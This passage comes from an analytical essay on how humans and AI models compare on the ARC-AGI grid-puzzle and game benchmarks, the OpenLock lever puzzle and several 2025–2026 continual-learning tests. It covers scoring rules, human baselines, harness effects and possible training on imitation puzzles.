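The 100 per cent figure should not be compared with a single model's score, because it pools the successes of a group. Pooling raises machine scores too. In the 2020 competition, the best program solved 20 per cent of the private puzzles, but 49 per cent were solved by at least one team. On the public evaluation set, an average person solves about 60 per cent of the puzzles, and 98.8 per cent were solved by at least one of about ten people. People were far ahead in 2020 on either comparison, but comparing the pooled human figure with the single best program would roughly double the apparent gap, from about 40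 percentage points to about 79.

The two-person rule also allowed some puzzles that few people can solve. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least two will succeed, which is enough for the puzzle to count as solvable by people.

### Pay, time and ambiguous puzzles

Both human studies probably understate what people can do when they try hard. The crowd-workers received $10 and could earn only $1 more for a right answer. They had no time limit per puzzle, but about a quarter of those given evaluation puzzles left before finishing. Counting every puzzle they skipped as a failure would lower the two-attempt average to 52.4 per cent, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 65.4 per cent. LeGris and colleagues accept that higher pay for correct answers might have changed the result.

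Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study earned much more. All 407 worked in a conference room in San Diego and received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. But with limited time, the bonus gave them a reason to give up quickly on difficult puzzles. The researchers counted a puzzle as failed if a participant viewed it for more than five seconds and moved on without solving it. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes. It would be useful to know how the same people would score with half an hour per puzzle, since the best AI results come from long and expensive reasoning.

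Some failures may be the fault of the puzzles. A puzzle's few examples can fit more than one rule, and a solver who finds a valid rule that the designer did not intend gets no credit. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the foundation has said that some of the ambiguity is deliberate. The post says this might explain the low human average, but that it is more likely the puzzles are just tricky. The post also predicted that no system would ever score above 95 per cent, but GPT-6.2 did so in November 2026.

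That score is evidence against widespread ambiguity, but it is not conclusive. A model gets two attempts at each puzzle, so it can give both answers when two are valid, and a model that has seen thousands of similar puzzles may have learned which kinds of rule their designers prefer. A few puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 may be faulty. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have scored exactly 98.5 per cent on it, so they may all be failing the same one or two puzzles. Those puzzles are worth checking for a mistake or a second valid answer.

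### Has mass training spoiled the test?

The ARC Prize Foundation itself argues that high scores on these tests no longer mean what they used to. Keeping puzzles private prevents a model from memorising them, but the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can still prepare a model indirectly. The developer asks a model to invent and solve new puzzles in the same style, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, a private one will probably resemble several that the model has already practised on, leaving it much less to work out during the test.

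The foundation believes this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence comes from a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as rows of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC assigns these colours to 3 and 6, so the model must have been trained on ARC material and recognised the format.

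A model's knowledge of the colour code is good evidence that it has seen ARC puzzles, but weak evidence that it was trained on large numbers of them. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model trained on a large part of the internet could have picked up the code from them. Knowing that 3 stands for green also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the exposure helped.

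Better evidence that developers train in this way comes from the competitions, where teams describe their methods openly. NVARC, the 2025 winner, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another entry whose developers generated more than 2.3 million ARC-like puzzles to train a model with about 200 million weights. NVARC's score of 24 per cent suggests that such training was far from sufficient for a small model in 2025, though it may do more for a large one. Gangloff and Hůla's experiment with number grids gives a reason to expect this. Their network handled new combinations of rules easily when its training had included the same pairs of rules together, and a developer who generates more puzzles leaves fewer pairs out of training.

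The foundation therefore seems right that the scores no longer measure developer-aware generalisation, which Chollet meant ARC-AGI to test, although the colour coding is weak evidence for this. Every serious entrant in 2026 had prepared for coloured grids with a hidden rule. The private puzzles were still new to the systems, and solving 91.25 per cent of them takes much more than memory, but the score reflects skill at a familiar kind of puzzle.

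Researchers could estimate the effect of practice by using the same method as for letter strings. They could replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols, use hexagonal cells, or use kinds of rule that puzzle generators rarely produce, then give the original and altered puzzles to both AI models and people. The foundation made a bigger change in its next test, ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static grids with games.

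### Is human puzzle experience a similar advantage?

People also bring relevant experience to these tests. Adults have seen tiled floors, jigsaws, map keys and computer games. Chollet and colleagues asked their participants about their jobs, mathematical background, programming and puzzle-solving, and found no clear link between any of these and their results. This suggests that doing puzzles as a hobby gives people little advantage, although self-reports are a crude measure. The comparison also can't show how much participants benefited from experience they all shared.

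People had far less direct practice than AI systems trained on millions of imitation ARC puzzles. An ARC-AGI-2 participant attempted about 33 test grids, and most had probably never seen such a puzzle before that day. At 2.3 minutes each, a person working eight hours every day would need about 30 years to get through 2.3 million puzzles. People rely mostly on general knowledge of objects and patterns, which the test allows for, while practising on imitation puzzles is closer to preparing for this particular test.

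*ARC-AGI-3* goes too far, however, in claiming that human reasoning, unlike AI reasoning, is not bound by knowledge of the subject. In a study by Dubey and colleagues, players took eleven times as long to finish a game when its graphics kept them from using what they already knew, and ARC puzzles still let people use their visual knowledge. People see a coloured picture in which they notice a square or a line of symmetry at once, whereas a language model usually receives rows of digits and has to work out which digits line up vertically. Some of the model's practice may only make up for this disadvantage.

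CompressARC, a small network that won a prize in the 2025 competition, had no prior training. Chollet and colleagues describe it as starting from random weights for each puzzle and training for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, about a third of what crowd-workers managed in two attempts. But it had no equivalent of a human childhood, so this comparison favours the crowd-workers.

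## Games without instructions: the ARC-AGI-3 test

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games with no instructions, list of rules or stated goal beyond winning. A grid puzzle comes with worked examples, but in these games the player has to find the evidence by acting. In a game called cd82, for instance, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a small picture at the top left of the screen.

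The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the format that all the games share. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The possible controls are five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, and each game uses only some of them. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

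The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment relied on hints like these. No ARC-AGI-3 player gets them, but players can still use Core Knowledge, as they can in the grid puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, this includes simple physics such as gravity.

To check that two of their games were different enough, the designers compared the lengths of programs that could solve them. For example, if each game needs a 100-line program, but a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, the games have too much in common. Nobody could run this check against every commercial video game, so the designers had to judge for themselves how much their games differed from those.

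The designers also had a program press buttons at random, and aimed for levels it would beat no more than once in 10,000 tries. They made exceptions for first levels. In the game ls20, random play beats the first level once in 355 tries.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for its competition. These hidden games are harder and share few rules with the public ones, so developers can gain less by training on imitations of the public games than they could with the earlier grid puzzles.

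### The human players

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the technical report lists 486 participants and 414 candidate games. Participants received about $130 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game but could restart their current level.

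People had up to 30 minutes for each game and were asked to finish after 20, but few needed that long. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the median failed attempt lasted 5.9. As in the ARC-AGI-2 study, the bonus gave people a reason to abandon a hard game and look for an easier one. Some did this so quickly and so often that the researchers discarded their sessions.

According to ARC Prize, people and models received the same prompt and a list of the available actions. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." But people saw the screen as a coloured picture, while models received it as text.

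This difference may have greatly hurt some models' performance. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20, which takes people about 10 actions. When the model received the screen as numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in six when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. Banwait ran each condition only once, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The foundation denies that reading the grid is the limiting factor for models, because some solved games from text once a harness gave them the right strategy.

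### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 scores players on how many actions they take as well as how many levels they complete. The foundation reasons that a player who quickly understands a game wastes few moves. In a 2025 preview, the winning program instead learned which actions changed the screen and then tried as many of them as it could to find a solution.

The measure is called relative human action efficiency. For each level that an AI system completes,

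level score = min(1.15, (human actions ÷ AI actions)²)

The test scores an AI by dividing the number of actions people take by the number the AI takes, then squaring the result. If people take 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Without the squaring, the AI that took 20 would score 50 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for an hour or simulate thousands of moves in code before acting, without lowering its score.

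In the official test, a model could not earn that 1 per cent. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The run in this example would end after 50 actions and score nothing for the level. The lowest possible score for completing a level is therefore 4 per cent.

Later levels count for more because they require a fuller understanding of the game. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The following invented game has five levels, like the illustration in the technical report.

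| Level (and weight) | Human actions | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 115% (144% before the cap) |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% |

The weighted average is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1.15) ÷ 15, or 33 per cent. The score for a game also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6 ÷ 15, or 40 per cent. The total score is the average over all the games.

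The technical report prints the formula differently, as min(1.15, human actions ÷ AI actions)². This squares the cap as well, so a level could score up to 132 per cent, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115. *Schema* (2026) and Banwait both print the version that matches the text. If an AI reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game and needs twice the human number of actions on the last, it scores 96.5 per cent by the report's formula and 85 per cent by the other.

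The human baseline has also changed. It was originally the second-best player's action count on each level. On 14 April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player and raised the cap from 100 to 115 per cent, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records. The old rule depended too much on luck, because an unlucky early choice in one game could put the best possible action count out of reach. The foundation says the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

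The median is taken only among people who completed the level. If their number is even, the foundation uses the slower of the middle two. People who got stuck don't affect the baseline, so an AI that scores 100 per cent has matched a typical successful player rather than a typical player.

### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation says people can solve 100 per cent of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this figure describes the players as a group, because the foundation included a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, had finished every level. The records for the 25 public games show how well people did.

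| Game | Attempts | Finished all levels |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 (42%) |

In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. Those who failed had often completed several levels, for which they receive credit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48 per cent. This is plausible given the 42 per cent who finished, though OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure. The average is probably lower on the hidden games, which are harder.

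An online commenter, momom2, calls the contrast between 100 per cent for people and less than 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose a measure that would produce it. This is a fair criticism of the slogan but less so of the finding, because the best model scored about 0.5 per cent in March 2026, and the gap between that and 48 per cent is still very large. momom2 also objects that the scoring hides superhuman performance, which became a real limitation within six months.

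### From half a per cent to 100

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. Between moves, the standard harness keeps only what the model writes down, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
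| July–September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. Completing the first level of a six-level game as efficiently as people earns 1/21 of that game's marks. A model that did this in about six of the 55 games and completed nothing else would therefore score 0.5 per cent.

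The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 solved five games no model had solved before and turned its tasks into algebra, writing equations for reflections. The standard harness gave models much the same minimal help throughout the year, so the rise from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in that column is mostly due to better models.

Smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 and 2.82 per cent. Both models would beat the average person on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but lose badly to that person on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Skill at one kind of unfamiliar problem was a poor guide to skill at the other, even though the same foundation designed both tests around the same basic concepts.

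### How the early models failed

In May 2026 ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used AI coding tools to compare each model's reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three kinds of failure.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth, another had applied paint. The model never combined the two actions to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

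Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks, and wasted moves testing that idea. The designers had tried to make prior knowledge of other games useless, but it hindered these models.

A third problem was that a model could win a level without understanding it. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets. It scored 2.04 per cent for the whole game. The first of seven levels is worth 1/28 of the marks, so the model earned about 57 per cent of that level's marks, which implies that people took about 28 actions.

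The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it rarely committed to one. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect but then kept suggesting that the game might be Pong or Tower of Hanoi.

### Forgetting every thought after every move

OpenAI argued in July that the standard harness had caused much of its models' confusion. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans and insights behind them.

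The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, vc33.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two settings changed. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and when the history grew too long, the software summarised it instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says that it trains its models to work this way and that ChatGPT uses the same settings.

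Forgetting may explain some of the failures from May. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering which game it was playing, as one might expect if it had to restart its reasoning after every move. Forgetting is a poorer explanation for the failures of Opus 4.7, which kept its wrong theories for whole levels. Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's own estimate for the average person on the same games.

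By September the effect of memory was much larger. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the harness preserved its reasoning, Astra did about equally well at every effort setting. In the standard harness it did much better with more effort, perhaps because it had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at each move. But it also did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

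The Provider Adapter is much closer to the human test than the standard harness is, so it allows a fairer comparison with people. The human players could remember why they made their last move and did not have to rely on notes to recover their thoughts after every key press. The match is still imperfect, because a model can keep a more exact record than human memory allows and the people had no notepad.

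The foundation keeps the standard harness so that it can compare different companies' models through the same simple interface. It also believes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should succeed under these conditions. That may be right, but the human players did not have to play under them. The foundation now publishes both scores. Even Astra's 62.7 per cent is higher than the 48 per cent estimated for people, and it was achieved on harder games.

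### When a harness supplies the solution

A harness can do much more than provide memory. To demonstrate the extreme case, the foundation released one that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying people's moves. By contrast, a setting that preserves a model's own reasoning contains no information about any game. Many harnesses fall between these two because their makers give the model a strategy.

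Zeng, Wang and colleagues released one such harness, Schema, in July and described it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. EMPA, the game-playing program by Tsividis and colleagues, worked in much the same way, but its makers had to provide the language for describing rules. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.3 per cent in the standard harness and 38.3 per cent with its memory restored.

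Schema doesn't include the rules of any game, but it does supply a method for finding a solution, and the foundation wanted to know whether models could come up with such a method themselves. Reruns also raised the score. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran the game again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, while each human player had a single attempt.

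Testing a harness on games its makers have never seen shows how much of its benefit is general. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games. One harness, from a team at Duke University, lets a model search its own history with code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game tr87, but left it at 0 on bp35.

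The foundation concludes from such results that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The example only partly supports this, because tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. A general method for searching one's own memory helped a great deal on one new game and not at all on another.

The foundation's competition is a stricter test because it scores entries only on hidden games. Entries run offline on one graphics processor for at most nine hours. The winner of the first milestone prize, in mid-2026, scored 1.21 per cent. Faisal reports that by December the research group Tufa Labs had won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent. Nobody has claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which requires 100 per cent.

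Two other entries show how much the design around a model can matter, even on hidden games. Frieder and Banwait both used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the same type of processor. Banwait's entry scored 16.53 per cent, while Frieder's scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder's agents test their guesses with short runs of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder also trained a version of the model by reinforcement learning, so the design around the model may not explain the whole difference.

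Banwait's results show the danger of relying on public games. In one run on those games, the agent completed 143 of the 183 levels, but it did worse on the hidden games. Some of that drop may have come from running out of time, since the public run took 8.2 hours for 25 games.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on hidden games without a harness that told it how to investigate them. According to ARC Prize, the model invented a compact notation for each game, with abbreviations for the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. In a separate test where ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. Models in July had needed people to suggest this way of working, but Astra did it unprompted two months later.

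### Fewer moves than the median player

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Its score could not reflect this because scores are capped at 115 per cent per level. Without the cap, using half as many actions as the human baseline would earn 400 per cent on a level.

The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games they eventually solved. The game-playing programs of the 2010s needed far more practice than people, but the best models now need less on small games of this kind.

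Two features of the human baseline complicate the comparison. It includes only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat. But those people earned $5 for finishing a game, with no bonus for using fewer moves. Pressing a key to see what happens was quick and didn't reduce their pay, so they may reasonably have tried things that a model would think through first. A bonus for saving moves would probably have lowered the human move counts, but nobody knows by how much.

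A score based on moves also leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. The human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus.

ARC Prize's analysis does not discuss whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The 25 public games had been available for months, and a developer could have generated imitations of them, as developers did with the grid puzzles. The hidden games were new to Astra and share few rules with the public ones, so the result is strong evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game quickly. The result is weaker evidence of developer-aware generalisation, because OpenAI knew the format and may have prepared for it.

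The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and it said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI had been achieved. It describes ARC-AGI-3 as narrow in scope and format. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal that a player can reach. Real work often lacks both properties, and its goals may be disputed. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

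## Lever puzzles: measuring what one task saves on the next

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 measures how well it plays new games. It doesn't measure transfer, which is how much the early levels of a game helped with the later ones, because nobody started a fresh copy of the model at the last level for comparison. A learner may do well on a new task because an earlier one helped or because it is good at such tasks anyway, and the score can be the same in both cases.

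To tell these apart, a researcher needs a baseline group that attempts the new task without the earlier one. The benefit of the earlier task is then a saving:

saving = (attempts without the earlier task − attempts with it) ÷ attempts without it

Suppose two players have practised on one puzzle and each solves the next in 10 attempts. If newcomers as able as the first player need 30 attempts, practice saved that player two-thirds of the attempts. If newcomers as able as the second player also need 10, practice saved nothing. The saving can also be negative, when the earlier task makes the next one harder.

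### Seven levers and a door

In *Human Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) built a puzzle called OpenLock to measure how much learning one task helps with the next. The player is in a virtual room with a locked door and seven levers, only four of which do anything. Each attempt allows two moves on the levers and one on the door, and then the room resets. Three sequences open the door, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all.

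The levers follow one of two causal structures:

- Common cause: the player must start with one particular lever. It frees the other three, and pushing any of those unlocks the door.
- Common effect: the player can start with any of three levers. Each of them frees the same fourth lever, which unlocks the door.

Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, calculated that an ideal player needs at most four attempts, one to work out what each lever does and one for each solution. They tested six reinforcement-learning programs of the time, with up to 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms, but practice on simpler rooms nearly always made the programs slower on the full puzzle.

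### People and language models compared

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) tested four language models from late 2025 on OpenLock and compared them with the students from the 2018 study. In the main condition, the models received a written description of the levers and a record of everything they had tried. For the transfer test, the prompt also listed the three solutions to another room with the same causal structure but a different layout.

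| | Attempts without earlier experience | Attempts with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.74 | 12.92 | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | −11% |

Without earlier experience, three of the four models needed significantly fewer attempts than people, and DeepSeek needed about as many. Gemini found all three solutions every time, while only 65 per cent of people did. The models' advantage came partly from reading the puzzles as text, while people worked from a picture. When given only images, GPT-5.2 averaged 27.6 attempts, far more than people, though Gemini still solved every room.

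People saved the most, however. Gemini's was the only statistically significant saving among the models, and GPT-5.2's apparent loss could easily be chance.

People and models also benefited from earlier experience at different points. It cut the attempts people needed for their first solution from 8.97 to 4.99, but no model found its first solution in significantly fewer attempts. For the second solution, Gemini's attempts fell from 3.30 to 1.13 and DeepSeek's from 7.52 to 5.57. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people bring an abstract causal structure into a new room and use it at once, while models must find a solution there before they can apply what they know. They call this difference qualitative and say it is not a matter of scale or data.

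### Does the experiment support that conclusion?

People and models had very different earlier experience. The 2018 students had played six rooms, each with three working levers and up to 30 attempts, while the models only read a list of solutions to one room. Xiang and colleagues say that people transfer after minimal exposure, often a single episode, but these students had more than that.

Playing also taught the students things unrelated to causal structure. In their rooms, the working levers were always grey and the useless ones white. Seven levers allow 42 ordered pairs of pushes, and ignoring the white ones leaves 12. A student who had learned only the colours would tend to find the first solution much sooner. The models had no such shortcut, because their list named levers by position and the colours could change between their rooms. Some of the students' saving on the first solution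 may come from learning the colours or the controls.

The 2018 study included a better test of whether people transfer the structure itself. Half of the students who practised used rooms with the same structure as the final one, and half used rooms with the other structure. Both groups had learned the colours and the controls. Students who had practised on the matching structure needed significantly fewer attempts, whichever structure the final room had. So Xiang and colleagues are right that people transfer causal structure, but the 33 per cent figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from it. They did not run this control on the models.

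A fast learner also has fewer attempts to save. Gemini found its first solution in 4.75 attempts with no earlier experience, slightly fewer than people needed after six practice rooms. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that a test with no room for improvement cannot reveal transfer. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction from education research that divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. If four attempts is the best anyone can do in OpenLock, people achieved 41 per cent of their possible saving and Gemini 34 per cent, a much smaller gap than between the uncorrected savings of 33 and 19 per cent.

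This correction improves the other models' results only slightly. Claude achieved 24 per cent of its possible saving and DeepSeek 13 per cent. DeepSeek started from nearly the same number of attempts as people, so a lack of room to improve can't explain why it saved so much less than people did.

The result for Claude is less certain than the table suggests. Xiang and colleagues tested whether each learner's saving differed from zero, but not whether people's saving was larger than Claude's. A rough calculation from their averages and spreads suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if people and Claude really saved the same number of attempts.

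Xiang and colleagues also point out that common-effect rooms were harder for the models than common-cause rooms. GPT-5.2, for example, solved every common-cause room but only two-thirds of the common-effect rooms. The paper says people showed no such difference, but this was true of the 2018 students only at first. By their fifth room, they needed significantly more attempts for common effect. The students who had practised on simpler rooms also found common effect harder.

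The experiment is good evidence that these four models made little use of a written solution when they entered a new room, but weak evidence that people and AI differ in kind. A fairer version would let the models play six rooms themselves, half of them with the wrong structure. Nobody appears to have run that version, or repeated the original with models from late 2026, which may do much better given how quickly ARC-AGI-3 scores rose that year.

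### Learning the same facts

The OpenLock models received their earlier experience in the prompt. A developer can instead fine-tune a model, which means training it further so that the experience is stored in its weights. Han and McClelland's 2025 paper, *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, compared fine-tuned models with people who had studied the same facts.

The facts came from an invented ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three US presidents by chess skill. Learners saw statements only about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Presley", and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. They judged each statement true or false and then saw the right answer. The test covered all ten pairs of names in both orders, so it included reversed statements and comparisons that required linking several facts.

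Han and McClelland recruited 72 people and kept the 54 who learned the original statements well enough. The models were DeepSeek 67B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Fine-tuning took 35 repetitions to pass 90 per cent accuracy, compared with ten for people, but every fine-tuned model eventually learned the statements perfectly.

| Accuracy on the test | Einstein ranked above Presley | Presley ranked above Einstein |
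|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | 79% | 73% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The practised statements made up a fifth of the test, and the models got these right, so they averaged only about 73 and 66 per cent on the rest. They did no better than chance on reversed statements, so a model could correctly judge that Lincoln was better than Presley and still be unable to judge whether Presley was better than Lincoln.

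The same models learned much faster when the statements stayed in the prompt, passing 90 per cent within two repetitions. They also did better on the test than the fine-tuned versions, but worse than people, even when they could reason in writing before answering.

People seem to have done better because they reorganised what they learned. In a questionnaire afterwards, 37 of the 54 said they had kept an explicit ranking in mind during the test, and they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others. Llama 3.1 answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put the complete ranking in the prompt, so it could reason from a ranking but had not built one unprompted. This fits the OpenLock results, in which models received separate solutions and had to extract the common structure themselves. But all three models are old, and newer ones that reason at length might well write out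 a ranking before answering.

### From one task to the next

Researchers have since tested whether AI agents improve over a series of tasks. In an early comparison, *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models got better at word games with experience, but more slowly and less steadily than eight human players.

Asawa and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026 on six kinds of work. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, such as "vrf" for a verified purchase. An agent that remembers the labels needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, some of the labels change, so the agent also has to discard what it learned about them. To measure the saving, Asawa and colleagues ran each system a second time without memory of earlier questions. Software can be tested this way,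 but a person can't attempt the same task again as a newcomer.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work in the prompt, achieved 25.4 per cent of the possible improvement. Software designed to manage memory was usually no better than this simple method. With GPT-5.4, the full record achieved 20.1 per cent for about $18 per run, while a memory system called ACE achieved 8.6 per cent for about $63. Another memory system, Mem0, matched the full record. Agents often stuck to early mistaken beliefs despite feedback. Asawa and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether 25 per cent is low by human standards.

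*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did include people. Its 20 text games, released in October 2026, have hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work does not. Each player repeats a game five or ten times. The table gives scores as a percentage of each game's reference score, usually the highest possible. The gain compares scores in the last few rounds with those in the first few.

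| Player | Best round | Average round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Claude Opus 5 without memory learned nothing from one round to the next, so its score came entirely from what it could already do, and it still scored higher than the average person. When Li and colleagues gave it a full record of earlier rounds and changed nothing else, it gained 11.4 points, about as much as the average person gained. In Claude Code it gained more than twice as much.

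Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human players scored higher than any agent. But they picked the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game, after seeing the results, so the "best person" differs from game to game. The average student scored and gained far less than the leading agents, although the agents could write code to analyse a game and the students could not.

Half of the games also test something close to what OpenLock tests, because the characters or layout change each round while the rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared each agent's progress on these games with its progress when every round was identical. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round when the rounds were identical and by 2.2 when they varied. The gap was smaller for Opus 5, which improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points respectively. Weaker agents sometimes remembered which menu position had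 worked and chose it again after the menu had changed. People did not play the identical rounds, so this comparison also lacks a human baseline.

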